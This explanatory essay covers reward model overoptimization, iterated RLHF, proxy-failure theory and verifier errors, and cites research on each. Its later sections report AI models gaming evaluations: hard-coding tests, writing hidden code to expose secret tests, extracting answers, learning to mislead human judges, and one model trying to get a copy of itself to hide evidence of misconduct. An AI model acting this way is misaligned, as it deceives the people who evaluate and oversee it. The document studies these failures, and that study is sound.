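Their theory explains the slow growth with a simple model in which answers have independent, normally distributed true values with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about any others. Even the best of those 2M is expected to beat the average by at most about σ√(2 ln 2M). The expected gain of any policy within K nats of its starting point is also at most σ√(2K). The smaller limit caps the gain, so optimizing beyond roughly ln M nats can gain nothing more from the data and risks exploiting the proxy.

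These studies and the 2022 one all use different scales, so there is no single number for how much overoptimization has shrunk. Within each study, larger reward models generally helped. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter direct judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak gold rating from 1,488 to 1,719. Several of the best runs were still at or near their peak when training ended, so a decline may only have been delayed. None of the policies had more than 8 billion parameters, so it is also unclear what errors much larger ones would exploit.

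Better reward models therefore seem to postpone the decline, but improving them by collecting more comparisons in advance takes a lot of data. If the safe amount of optimization grows like the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons, as Aouad and colleagues suggest, each extra nat of optimization requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. Their theory assumes that the comparisons are chosen without any knowledge of the answers' true values, and they leave open how much better a developer could do by choosing comparisons during training.

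## How often must a reward model be corrected with fresh judgements?

Developers can keep collecting comparisons after training starts. They can train a policy against a reward model for a while, ask people to compare the new policy's answers, retrain the reward model on those judgements and resume training the policy. Researchers call this *iterated RLHF*. It queries the true objective near the points the optimizer has reached, so the fourth step of the argument, that nobody does this while the policy trains, doesn't fully apply.

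Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe the procedure as widespread in industry. They cite developers' papers including OpenAI's on InstructGPT and Anthropic's on training a "helpful and harmless" assistant. Both date from 2022, so they are weak evidence of what developers do in 2025 and 2026, but they suggest that a permanently fixed reward model was already a simplification in 2022. According to Wolf and colleagues, Anthropic's team turned to iteration because its reward models had little data on high-scoring answers, which are the ones a policy learns to give, and were unreliable on them.

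Even with repeated batches of fresh judgements, the policy trains against a fixed reward model between batches, though for shorter periods. Any errors the policy finds in the reward model during that time go uncorrected until the next batch. The fourth step therefore holds within each round, and the damage depends on how far the policy moves before the next correction.

### What extra rounds should achieve

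Gao and colleagues worked out how much iteration should help if their curve for reinforcement learning holds in every round. As before, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a single round gives a true score of d(α − β ln d). If k rounds split the distance equally, each round covers d/k and adds (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)). The total is:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

At a given distance d, using k rounds instead of one adds βd·ln k to the true score. In the earlier example with α at 1 and β at 0.4, the true score peaked at 1.8 after a single round covering 20 nats. Covering the same distance in four rounds would raise the score to 4.3.

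The policy can also go further before its true score peaks. The slope of the new curve is α − β ln d + β ln k − β. Setting this to zero gives ln d = α/β − 1 + ln k, and substituting that into the formula gives a score of βd. The peak is therefore at:

distance = k·e^(α/β − 1)

true score = k·β·e^(α/β − 1)

Under these assumptions, the best plan is to take each round to its own peak, retrain the reward model and repeat. Every round then adds the same distance and the same gain, so after k rounds both totals are k times their single-round values. This would be true of a single-round curve of any shape. In the example, four rounds would reach a true score of 7.2. The distance would be four times as large as after one round, and the KL divergence would be sixteen times as large, at about 320 nats.

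The result depends on two assumptions, one of which is that α and β stay the same in every round. Each new reward model would have to be as accurate around the latest policy as the first was around the starting policy, and there would have to be as much room for improvement as before. The room for improvement can't stay the same indefinitely if there is a limit to how good an answer can be.

The other assumption is that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues base this on observing that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root grows steadily. But if a later round has to undo what the policy learned in an earlier one, some of that distance is wasted.

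The formula also can't hold for very large k. At a fixed distance, β ln k grows without limit as k increases, which would imply that enough tiny rounds could produce an arbitrarily high true score. This happens because the single-round curve is unreliable near zero distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the result holds only up to some maximum number of rounds, and they leave finding that maximum to further research.

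Iteration also doesn't change α, which they link to random noise in the reward model's scores. They link β to mistakes on unfamiliar answers, and iteration helps with these because fresh judgements make those answers familiar.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues tested repeated rounds of reward model training, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for methods that learn from human feedback, and the gold model compared the answers in each pair. The team trained a new proxy on these comparisons, then optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps. The KL penalty was at least a hundred times weaker than the one cited for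 InstructGPT, so the policies could move far from their starting point.

Overoptimization shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed at around 200 nats and then fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model each time still had positive gold scores at those distances. But the gains mostly flattened after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design the team tried.

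The best results came from training each proxy on all the comparisons collected so far. The fourth-round proxy therefore had four times as much data as the first, which explains some of its advantage. But proxies trained on only the latest batch also did much better than the first-round proxy, with the same number of comparisons. The main difference was that their comparisons covered answers from a policy that had already trained against a reward model. I think this is the most useful result for the argument, because it separates the benefit of fresh judgements on such answers from the benefit of more judgements.

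Older comparisons were still worth keeping, probably because they covered answers that the latest policy no longer produced. Refitting a Gaussian process likewise uses all the readings, old and new.

The team also tried reusing the old reward models themselves, by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score or averaging their weights. At 70 million parameters, none of these methods was clearly better than using the newest model alone. At 160 million, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score were both, by the fourth round, nearly as good as pooling the data.

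Results depended heavily on which policy each round started from, and restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Comparable runs that restarted improved every time. Starting each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement on average but didn't rescue the runs that had overoptimized badly.

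These results don't match the formula's prediction that every round gains as much as the first. They aren't a clean test of it, though, because the formula describes policies that continue from where the previous round ended, and those did worst. The most successful policies returned to the starting point each round, so their distances didn't accumulate.

Part of the reason may be that the rounds were too long. A round that runs far enough past its peak ends in a loss, and four such rounds would lose four times as much. Wolf and colleagues note that early stopping matters more when policies carry on from earlier rounds, and their policies might have kept improving with shorter rounds. The experiment used small models and an artificial judge, so it's unclear whether gains would flatten after three rounds for a large model with human judges.

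### Why a policy is harder to correct than a search

Bayesian optimization doesn't have this trouble recovering from a mistake. In the building example, once a reading had corrected the desk's score, GP-UCB compared every spot afresh. Its earlier choice of the desk had no further effect, except that it had produced a useful reading.

Retraining the reward model doesn't change the policy's weights, so the bad behaviour remains until further training removes it. The policy is trained on answers it generates itself. If it now rarely generates good answers, the new reward model has few of them to reward.

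An overoptimized policy can be slow to recover even after its reward model is corrected. Suppose a policy has learned to give a padded answer 99.9% of the time and a good answer 0.1% of the time, and the corrected reward model scores the padded answer 0 and the good one 1. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning for policies, the average size of each update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the good answer. This is about 0.001 for the overoptimized policy and 0.25 for a policy that gives each answer half the time, so the overoptimized policy at first improves about 250 times more slowly.

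Wolf and colleagues likewise attribute the poor results of the policies that continued from one round to the next to their answers becoming less varied after prolonged training. The KL penalty helped little because it measured distance from the policy at the start of the current round, so a policy that started the round in a poor state was penalised for moving away from it.

Restarting makes iterated RLHF more like Bayesian optimization, because it keeps the earlier judgements but not the earlier choices. However, every round has to repeat the earlier training, and the policy can move only as far from the original model as one round takes it.

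### Few refits, but still many queries

Bayesian optimization can also work with few corrections. *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches* (Li and Scarlett, 2021) gives an algorithm that makes T queries in at most ⌈log₂ log₂ T⌉ + 1 batches and receives the results only at the end of each batch. A million queries take at most six batches. For the usual kernels, the algorithm's total regret is still close to the lowest any algorithm could achieve.

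The algorithm keeps a list of points that could still be the best. Within a batch, it applies uncertainty sampling to that list, so it needs no observed values until the batch ends. When the results arrive, it removes every point whose upper confidence bound is below the highest lower bound on the list. It then starts a new batch with the remaining points.

The size of each batch is the square root of the product of T and the previous batch's size. When T is a million queries, the first four batches have about 1,000, 32,000, 178,000 and 422,000 queries, and a fifth uses up the rest. The first batch has to be short because the algorithm hasn't ruled anything out yet and may be querying very bad points. By the later batches, it has ruled out most of those points, so it can safely wait longer for results.

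The benefit of extra batches falls off quickly. For the squared exponential kernel, ignoring logarithmic factors, an optimizer with two batches would make about 10,000 of its million queries in the first batch. With four batches, it would make about 1,600 in the first. This is a little like the flattening after three rounds of iterated RLHF, though the causes may be quite different.

The algorithm needs few refits, but it still evaluates all million of its choices on the true objective, so its success doesn't show that a reward model needs only six small batches of judgements. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, each proxy learned from comparisons on 1,000 instructions. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps, during which the proxy received no gold scores for the policy's answers.

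The algorithm also queries the points where its predictions are most uncertain. In iterated RLHF, people usually compare answers that the policy already tends to produce, so they may never see a better kind of answer that the reward model underrates. The algorithm can also drop a bad point immediately, whereas a policy may take a long time to stop producing a bad answer.

### How far the world can move between corrections

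*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) addresses timing more directly, using a model of a person directing a robot. The person cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the robot's objective. Because resources are limited, beyond a certain point the robot can increase the included attributes only by reducing the omitted ones.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can't add up to more than 100 because users' attention is limited. The designers use revenue and engagement as the proxy because those two are easier to measure.

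The table follows this system from an invented starting point, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first, and going slightly too far does little harm, but the losses then grow quickly. Raising revenue and engagement from 5 to 6 lowers true utility by only half a point, but raising them from 6 to 7 lowers it by 3.5, and the last small step reduces it by nearly 2.

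Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a robot optimizing a fixed proxy settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. They also prove that optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually makes things arbitrarily bad if the missing attributes can fall far enough and a condition called compactness holds. Compactness means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

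Letting the person check the world at regular intervals, and then either change the proxy or switch the robot off, isn't enough by itself. The robot could destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check, so in the worst case the person can do no better than switch it off immediately.

A guarantee becomes possible if the robot never wastes resources. The person should then choose the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, those where a little more of the limited resource adds the most true utility. In the example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its current value. At the start, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 1/4 and the other two have 1/12, so the designers chose the right proxy. By the third row of the table, diversity and well-being are more sensitive, so the designers should switch to them.

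Each proxy is reliable only in a region around the state where the person chose it, so the person must check again before the robot leaves that region. If the robot's speed is at most ε and the person checks after every interval δ, the robot can move at most εδ between checks, and that distance must stay within the region. A robot that changes the world twice as fast needs checks twice as often. For RLHF, this suggests scheduling new judgements by how far the policy has moved rather than by elapsed time or the number of training steps.

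In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when proxies fail. In his example, someone cares about the sum of happiness, x, and beauty, y, but their robot optimizes only happiness. Neither can be negative, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y to at most 20. The robot ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0. If both began at 3, the total falls from 6 to 4.25, but if both began at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't guarantee that optimizing the proxy will make things worse than they were at the start.

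Compactness is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value. Neth shows this by passing the total through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The states keep their order and the proxy still leads to the same poor result, but compactness no longer holds.

He proposes two replacement conditions. First, if every best possible state has some attribute above its minimum that the proxy leaves out, maximizing the proxy can't reach a best state. The second, stronger condition is that some missing attribute is above its minimum now, and its fall to the minimum would leave the world worse than it is today, whatever else improved. Optimizing the proxy will then eventually do net harm. The case that began at 3 meets the second condition and the case that began at 2 doesn't, which matches what happened in each.

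Neth also objects to updating the proxy, because to find the most sensitive attributes, the person has to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility. He asks why someone who could do that would use a proxy at all.

One reply to this objection is that people can judge a language model's answer as a whole without listing everything they care about, but judging every answer would cost too much. It therefore makes sense to use a proxy and check it occasionally against their judgements. The objection is much stronger when nobody can measure the true objective at all.

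Neth suggests a less demanding strategy, optimizing the proxy until things get worse, then stopping and looking for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling. He acknowledges that even this can be difficult, because the effects may be delayed or have some other cause.

### Is an exploitable reward model only a cost in data?

When GPT-4 was among the newest models, two AI safety researchers, Ryan Greenblatt and Adam Gleave, debated how serious the problem is. Gleave had argued that if one AI system scores another, the system being scored will get higher scores by exploiting the scorer's mistakes than by doing its task. Greenblatt thought that in ordinary RLHF this would mainly increase the number of human judgements needed.

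In his view, when the policy finds an error in the reward model, the resulting answers appear among those that people compare, and the retrained reward model stops rewarding them. The policy may then find another error, which can be corrected in the same way. The reward model only has to be accurate enough about the answers that the current policy gives, and each update lets the developers optimize a little more. Greenblatt added that RLHF seemed to need less data as models got larger, and that companies had strong commercial reasons to improve it further.

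Gleave mostly agreed about ordinary RLHF. He thought that, at worst, the policy would move from one exploit to another without becoming useful, which would probably not be very dangerous. But he expected that it could need a very large amount of extra data, perhaps growing exponentially when it might otherwise have grown linearly.

Suppose a reward model wrongly rewards twenty tricks, which a policy can use in any combination. If one correction teaches the reward model to ignore a trick wherever it appears, twenty corrections are enough. If each correction fixes only the exact combination that people saw, it could take about a million. In the second case, as Gleave pointed out, developers might as well drop the reward model and train the policy directly on human judgements.

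He expected the problem to get worse when developers train a model to do something new. RLHF may work with little data today because it mostly brings out abilities the model already has. Teaching new ones would take far more training, and people might not supply judgements quickly enough to keep up with the exploits.

Attempts to repair Go programs give some evidence of how well corrections generalize. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program. The opponent won mainly with the "cyclic attack", which gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

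KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the repaired versions. KataGo now defended well against the original opponent, but new opponents could still beat it. Against the version from December 2023, one opponent won 65% of games with a variant of the cyclic attack. Another won 91% with an unrelated trick that got KataGo to give away stones, though this worked less well when KataGo searched more positions per move. The developers added examples of both, but another cyclic variant then won 56% of games against the version from May 2024, even when that version searched very deeply.

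Tseng and colleagues also tried something closer to iterated RLHF. They trained KataGo against the latest opponent, trained the opponent against the repaired KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. With moderate search, each repaired version soon won more than 95% of games against the opponent it had trained on. It usually beat the earlier opponents too, probably because its training data still included games from those rounds.

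But when KataGo used a moderate amount of search, its final version lost 81% of its games to a new opponent trained with less than 5% as much computing power. The new opponent started from an early version of the original opponent and found another cyclic attack without ever playing the intermediate versions of KataGo. To a person, these attacks look like minor variations on the same trick and are about equally easy to defend against. KataGo apparently had to learn each one separately, which is the resource-intensive kind of correction that worried Gleave.

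The results also fit part of Greenblatt's view, because the repairs worked against the opponents KataGo had trained on. In RLHF, the finished product is the policy, so the reward model doesn't have to withstand every opponent someone might train later. The Go opponents could also use any strategy that won, while a KL penalty usually keeps a language model near its starting point. The experiment is therefore better evidence that corrections can generalize badly than that RLHF will fail.

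Gleave and Greenblatt also disagreed about whether brief exploitation does lasting damage. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behaviour, even temporarily, could train part of the system to work against its developers, and that later corrections might only teach it to fool them better. Greenblatt saw little reason to expect this. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, early exploitation did have a lasting effect on the policies that failed to recover, but the effect was low scores rather than deception.

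Gleave suggested a precaution that would help in either case. Developers could train a policy, collect judgements of its answers, use them to correct the reward model, and then retrain the policy from its last checkpoint. They could repeat this until people approved of the result, and only then move on. He expected this to need much more data than ordinary RLHF, but the policy they kept would not have trained on rewards that people had found to be wrong. Restarting from the original model, which worked best for Wolf and colleagues, is a simpler version of this.

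All of this relies on people noticing when an answer is bad. Gleave expected the correction to fail on tasks too complex for people to judge, where more frequent checks would not help. Greenblatt thought an argument similar to his own would still apply if AI systems helped with the judging. Gleave saw one way this could work: the judging model could recognize confusing cases and answer "I don't know", so that people and their AI assistants could examine them more closely. But he noted that detecting inputs designed to fool a model was itself far from solved. The Go experiments didn't face this difficulty, because the rules determine who won each game, yet KataGo was still open to the same kind of attack after nine rounds of correct feedback.

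## What if the evaluation is itself only a proxy?

Much current training of language models replaces the reward model with a *verifier*, a program that scores every output, to get feedback as reliable as KataGo's. Researchers call this method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes two common kinds of verifier. One compares the model's answer with a known solution, and the other runs the model's code against tests.

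Training a policy against a verifier has the same form as Bayesian optimization, because the policy produces an output and the verifier evaluates it. If the verifier's score were the true objective, the fourth step of the argument, that nobody queries the true objective while the policy trains, would be false. If the score only approximates the true objective, a proof of low regret applies to the score, not to what the developer wants.

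### What a biased evaluation costs

Let g be the function that the evaluation returns, and suppose that it differs from the true objective f by at most ε at every point. With x̂ and x⋆ again standing for the chosen point and the best one, the regret splits into three parts:

f(x⋆) − f(x̂) = [f(x⋆) − g(x⋆)] + [g(x⋆) − g(x̂)] + [g(x̂) − f(x̂)]

The part f(x⋆) − g(x⋆) is the amount by which the evaluation underrates the best point, and g(x̂) − f(x̂) is the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. Neither can be more than ε. The part in the middle can't be more than the regret in g, because g(x⋆) is no higher than the maximum of g. So in each round:

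regret in f ≤ regret in g + 2ε

Over T rounds, the total regret in f is at most the total regret in g plus 2εT. More queries shrink the average regret in g towards zero, as in the proof for GP-UCB, but they do not reduce the 2ε per round.

In the building example, suppose direct sunlight makes the sensor at the desk read 4 degrees too high, so it shows 26 °C when the desk is at 22 °C. The server room is at 25 °C. The full loop tries the desk, tries the basement once, and then returns to the desk for good because the desk has the highest readings. It loses 3 degrees in nearly every round. After a hundred rounds its total regret is 303 degrees, compared with 300 for the version with no sensors. Random noise wouldn't do this, because random errors average out over repeated readings.

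The 2ε is a worst case, though. If every sensor read 4 degrees too high, ε would be 4, but the hottest spot would still have the highest reading, so the search would still pick it. An evaluation can also be right almost everywhere and still mislead the search. Suppose a verifier wrongly passes ten broken programs out of a million and correctly fails the rest. A thorough search will then return one of the ten.

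### A test suite with a loophole

Suppose a policy has to write a program that determines whether a year is a leap year. The test suite checks 1900 and 2023, which are not leap years, and 2000 and 2024, which are. The correct rule is that a leap year is divisible by 4, but not by 100 unless it is also divisible by 400.

| Program | Tests passed | Share of years right, 2000 to 2399 |
|---|---|---|
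| Applies the full rule | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Says yes to every year divisible by 4 | 3 of 4 | 99% |
| Says yes only to 2000 and 2024 | 4 of 4 | 76% |

The program that hard-codes the expected outputs gets full marks, and the nearly correct program scores lower. If the policy settles on the hard-coded program, its regret in g is zero. The correct program's test score is no lower than its true value, but the hard-coded program's score is 0.24 too high, which is exactly how much worse it is than the correct program.

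Running the tests again won't expose the problem. The four results would be the same if 2000 and 2024 were the only leap years, and then the hard-coded program would be right and the full rule wrong. Moya and colleagues prove a general version of this for a verifier that accepts every correct answer and also some incorrect ones, which they call hacks. The record of training looks the same whether or not the accepted answers are correct. No method that uses only this record is guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing correct answers. Neither a longer record nor a penalty for moving away from the starting policy changes that.

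They also work out when correctness falls as the reward rises. If the verifier accepts a share p of the answers, and a share q of those are hacks, then the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). If acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while hacks go from 30% to 50% of accepted answers, the reward rises by a third but correct answers fall from 42% to 40%. Hacks affect the policy's updates in proportion to how common they already are, so they can reinforce themselves. In a simple simulation, correctness improved along with the reward when hacks started as 10% of accepted answers. It improved and then declined when they started at 30%, and declined throughout when they started at 50%.

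Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. Their verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The loophole was about as easy to find as possible, because the model had already learned from examples that exploited it. The experiment therefore shows how far acceptance and accuracy can diverge, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

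### Which errors matter

Measuring the gap between g and f is usually impossible because nobody can compute f for every output. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where this is possible. The model had to name the features, such as the user's role, that led a set of access rules to allow or block an action. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so a program can work out exactly which features each decision depends on.

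One of their verifiers checked whether the features the model named were enough to determine the decision, but it did not penalize irrelevant ones. Over 150 training steps, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three were enough. Its final score from this verifier was 0.940, but its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. When the team trained the same model on the exact score instead, the true score rose to 0.871, averaged over two runs. This supports one part of the argument, that optimizing hard is fine when each output is evaluated correctly.

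Several of the other faulty verifiers did little or no harm. One couldn't distinguish between three related features, and training against it still raised the true score to 0.844. The team explains the difference by how often a verifier ranks the worse of two explanations higher. The verifier that rewarded padding did this in about 21% of comparisons, while the one that confused related features did it in only 3%. The harmful effect of rewarding padding was in the same direction in all ten replication runs and clear in seven, but its size varied, and the models had only about 4 billion parameters.

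Another approach treats a verifier's mistakes as noise and corrects for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the reward so that it is right on average, given the rates at which the verifier accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. Suppose it accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. If an accepted answer earns 1.29 and a rejected one loses 0.14, wrong answers average 0 and correct ones 1. The paper reports that its corrections improve reasoning under both artificial and real verifier errors.

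This works for random errors, but the hard-coded leap-year program passes every time, so it would always receive 1.29, the same as a program that works. An overall error rate can't distinguish the two programs, because the error depends on which program the policy has written.

### When models exploit real tests

Arunkumar and colleagues describe verifiers in mathematics and code as exact. That seems too strong for code, since they also cite Rajan's 2026 finding that 28.5% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs, accept an incorrect fix.

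In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol whose result depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating. The test has more than a hundred coding tasks, which, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, take people from a few minutes to a day. METR estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

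METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol made intermediate submissions with hidden code that would reveal the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up.

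| How METR treats the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement, but the gap between them is more informative here than any single number. An automatic scorer that checked only results would have given the highest estimate, more than twenty times the usual one. METR was testing a finished model, so the result doesn't show what caused the cheating. But if a developer had used the same scorer as a verifier during training, every successful cheat would have received full reward.

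(OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says that it didn't change its conclusions as a result.)

Other tests show that cheating rates vary widely between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, published in May 2026, gives models tasks that they can complete properly or by exploiting the evaluation. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, counts shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports its results. The security company Gray Swan runs a similar tracker, which Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* covers.

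| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| CheatBench | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 78% (Grok) |
| Gray Swan's tracker | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's tracker and 11% on CheatBench, so the rate depends on the tasks as well as the model. Most of these shortcuts are far less serious than the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

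How often agents exploit tests depends heavily on the wording and difficulty of the task. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested three commercial coding agents and found that all of them exploited the tests far more often when the problem was ambiguous. The agents hard-coded test cases at most 2.1% of the time in one set of results and between 22% and 44% of the time in another. *EvilGenie* also found less exploitation among more capable models overall, but couldn't rule out that the behaviour had moved to harder problems. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) selected tasks hard enough to provoke exploitation, so a high rate there would be weak evidence about ordinary work.

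The best counterevidence comes from *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks. Language models searched all 2,912 trials by fourteen models for exploits, and people checked what they found. Only 38 trials, or 1.3%, contained an attempt, and no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. GPT-5.6 Sol tried and failed to guess the secret numbers that generated the hidden tests. Google's Argon hard-coded fast answers for some functions it could see, but those answers failed the hidden checks. Eight attempts earned some reward, but setting those scores to zero lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points.

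These models had many chances to exploit the graders and gained almost nothing. But *OWE-Bench* measures finished models, which get far fewer tries at a grader than a policy gets during training. A trick that works once in ten thousand attempts would probably not appear in 2,912 trials, but a training run that generates millions of answers would reward it hundreds of times.

### Judges who become easier to mislead

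So far we have treated human judgement as the true objective f. But if a judge can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, new judgements will help the reward model predict what the judge will say, but not which answers are correct.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes this worse. They used questions about long stories and programming problems, all with known right answers. For the story questions, they trained policies against two reward models, one built from judgements of similar answers and the other from general preferences between chatbots. For the programming problems, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes to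 judge each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Judges who checked programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the policy was trained than before, so they hadn't become careless. In one case, the trained policy's program passed every test a judge wrote but only 26.8% of the real ones. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the real tests, and its faults were easier to see.

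The study became a standard example of the danger, but part of it has not held up. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll re-examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts). The reward models never saw the stories that the questions were about, so they couldn't identify the correct answers. The policy saw only the opening of each story, which in about 86 to 88% of cases wasn't enough to answer the question. In those cases, it could only learn to give answers that sounded correct.

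The re-examination repeated the experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it stayed around 50%. Shortening the stories again, while keeping the newer model, stopped accuracy from rising much above chance but didn't reproduce the original pattern, in which reward rose as accuracy fell. The original researchers replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation, because people often don't have time to read a long source.

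The re-examination covered only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problems cut short. So the figures in the table are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but better evidence about what happens when an evaluation leaves out what matters, which corresponds to a very large ε in the derivation. Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness, which became more accurate and misled people far less often.

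There are other signs that optimizing for approval can make it a worse measure of quality. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training with human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the same training made empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language much more common. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs, and mentions a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

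Even critics of the study by Wen and colleagues accept that optimizing for feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products trained on users' reactions. They doubt it happens as much when developers pay people to judge answers carefully.

### Evaluations that come close to the truth

A proof checker confirms that every line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines and the axioms. If someone has stated a theorem correctly and wants to know whether it is true, a proof that passes answers their question, however strange it looks or however hard the optimizer searched for it. Apart from bugs in the checker, ε is then practically zero.

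When a proof checker is the evaluation, the weak point is the statement of the theorem. Suppose someone wants a proof that there are positive whole numbers for which a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. The smallest solution has d = 422,481, but if they forget to write "positive", the checker will accept a proof that sets all four numbers to zero. A person can usually catch this by reading one line, which is much easier than checking the proof. This doesn't work for most software, because a full statement of what the program should do may be as long as the program itself.

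Developers can also repair a test suite once they have seen an exploit. In the leap-year example, they could replace the four fixed tests with twenty years drawn at random from 2000 to 2399 for each run. The hard-coded program would pass all twenty about 0.4% of the time, while the program that is right for 99% of years would pass about 86% of the time. The scores would then rank the programs correctly. This repair needs a reliable source of correct answers for the new tests, which is easy to find for a calendar and harder for a research project.

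Without such a source, someone can check a sample of the policy's own outputs. This queries the true objective at the chosen points and measures how much the verifier overrates them. If 100 randomly chosen accepted answers are all correct, then with 95% confidence fewer than 3% of accepted answers are wrong.

Moya and colleagues used such audits during training. Their method pushed the policy away from accepted answers that an audit showed to be wrong, without slowing the rise in the overall acceptance rate. In the digits task, auditing every accepted answer raised correctness to 97.2%, compared with 2.2% without audits, and auditing a quarter of them still gave 95.2%. It is encouraging that partial auditing worked nearly as well, but all the hacks in this task were alike, so catching a few helped with the rest. The Go experiments suggest that repairs won't always carry over so well to new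 exploits.

Audits also depend on the auditor noticing the problem. METR warns that if later models appear to misbehave much less, it may be because they have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct.

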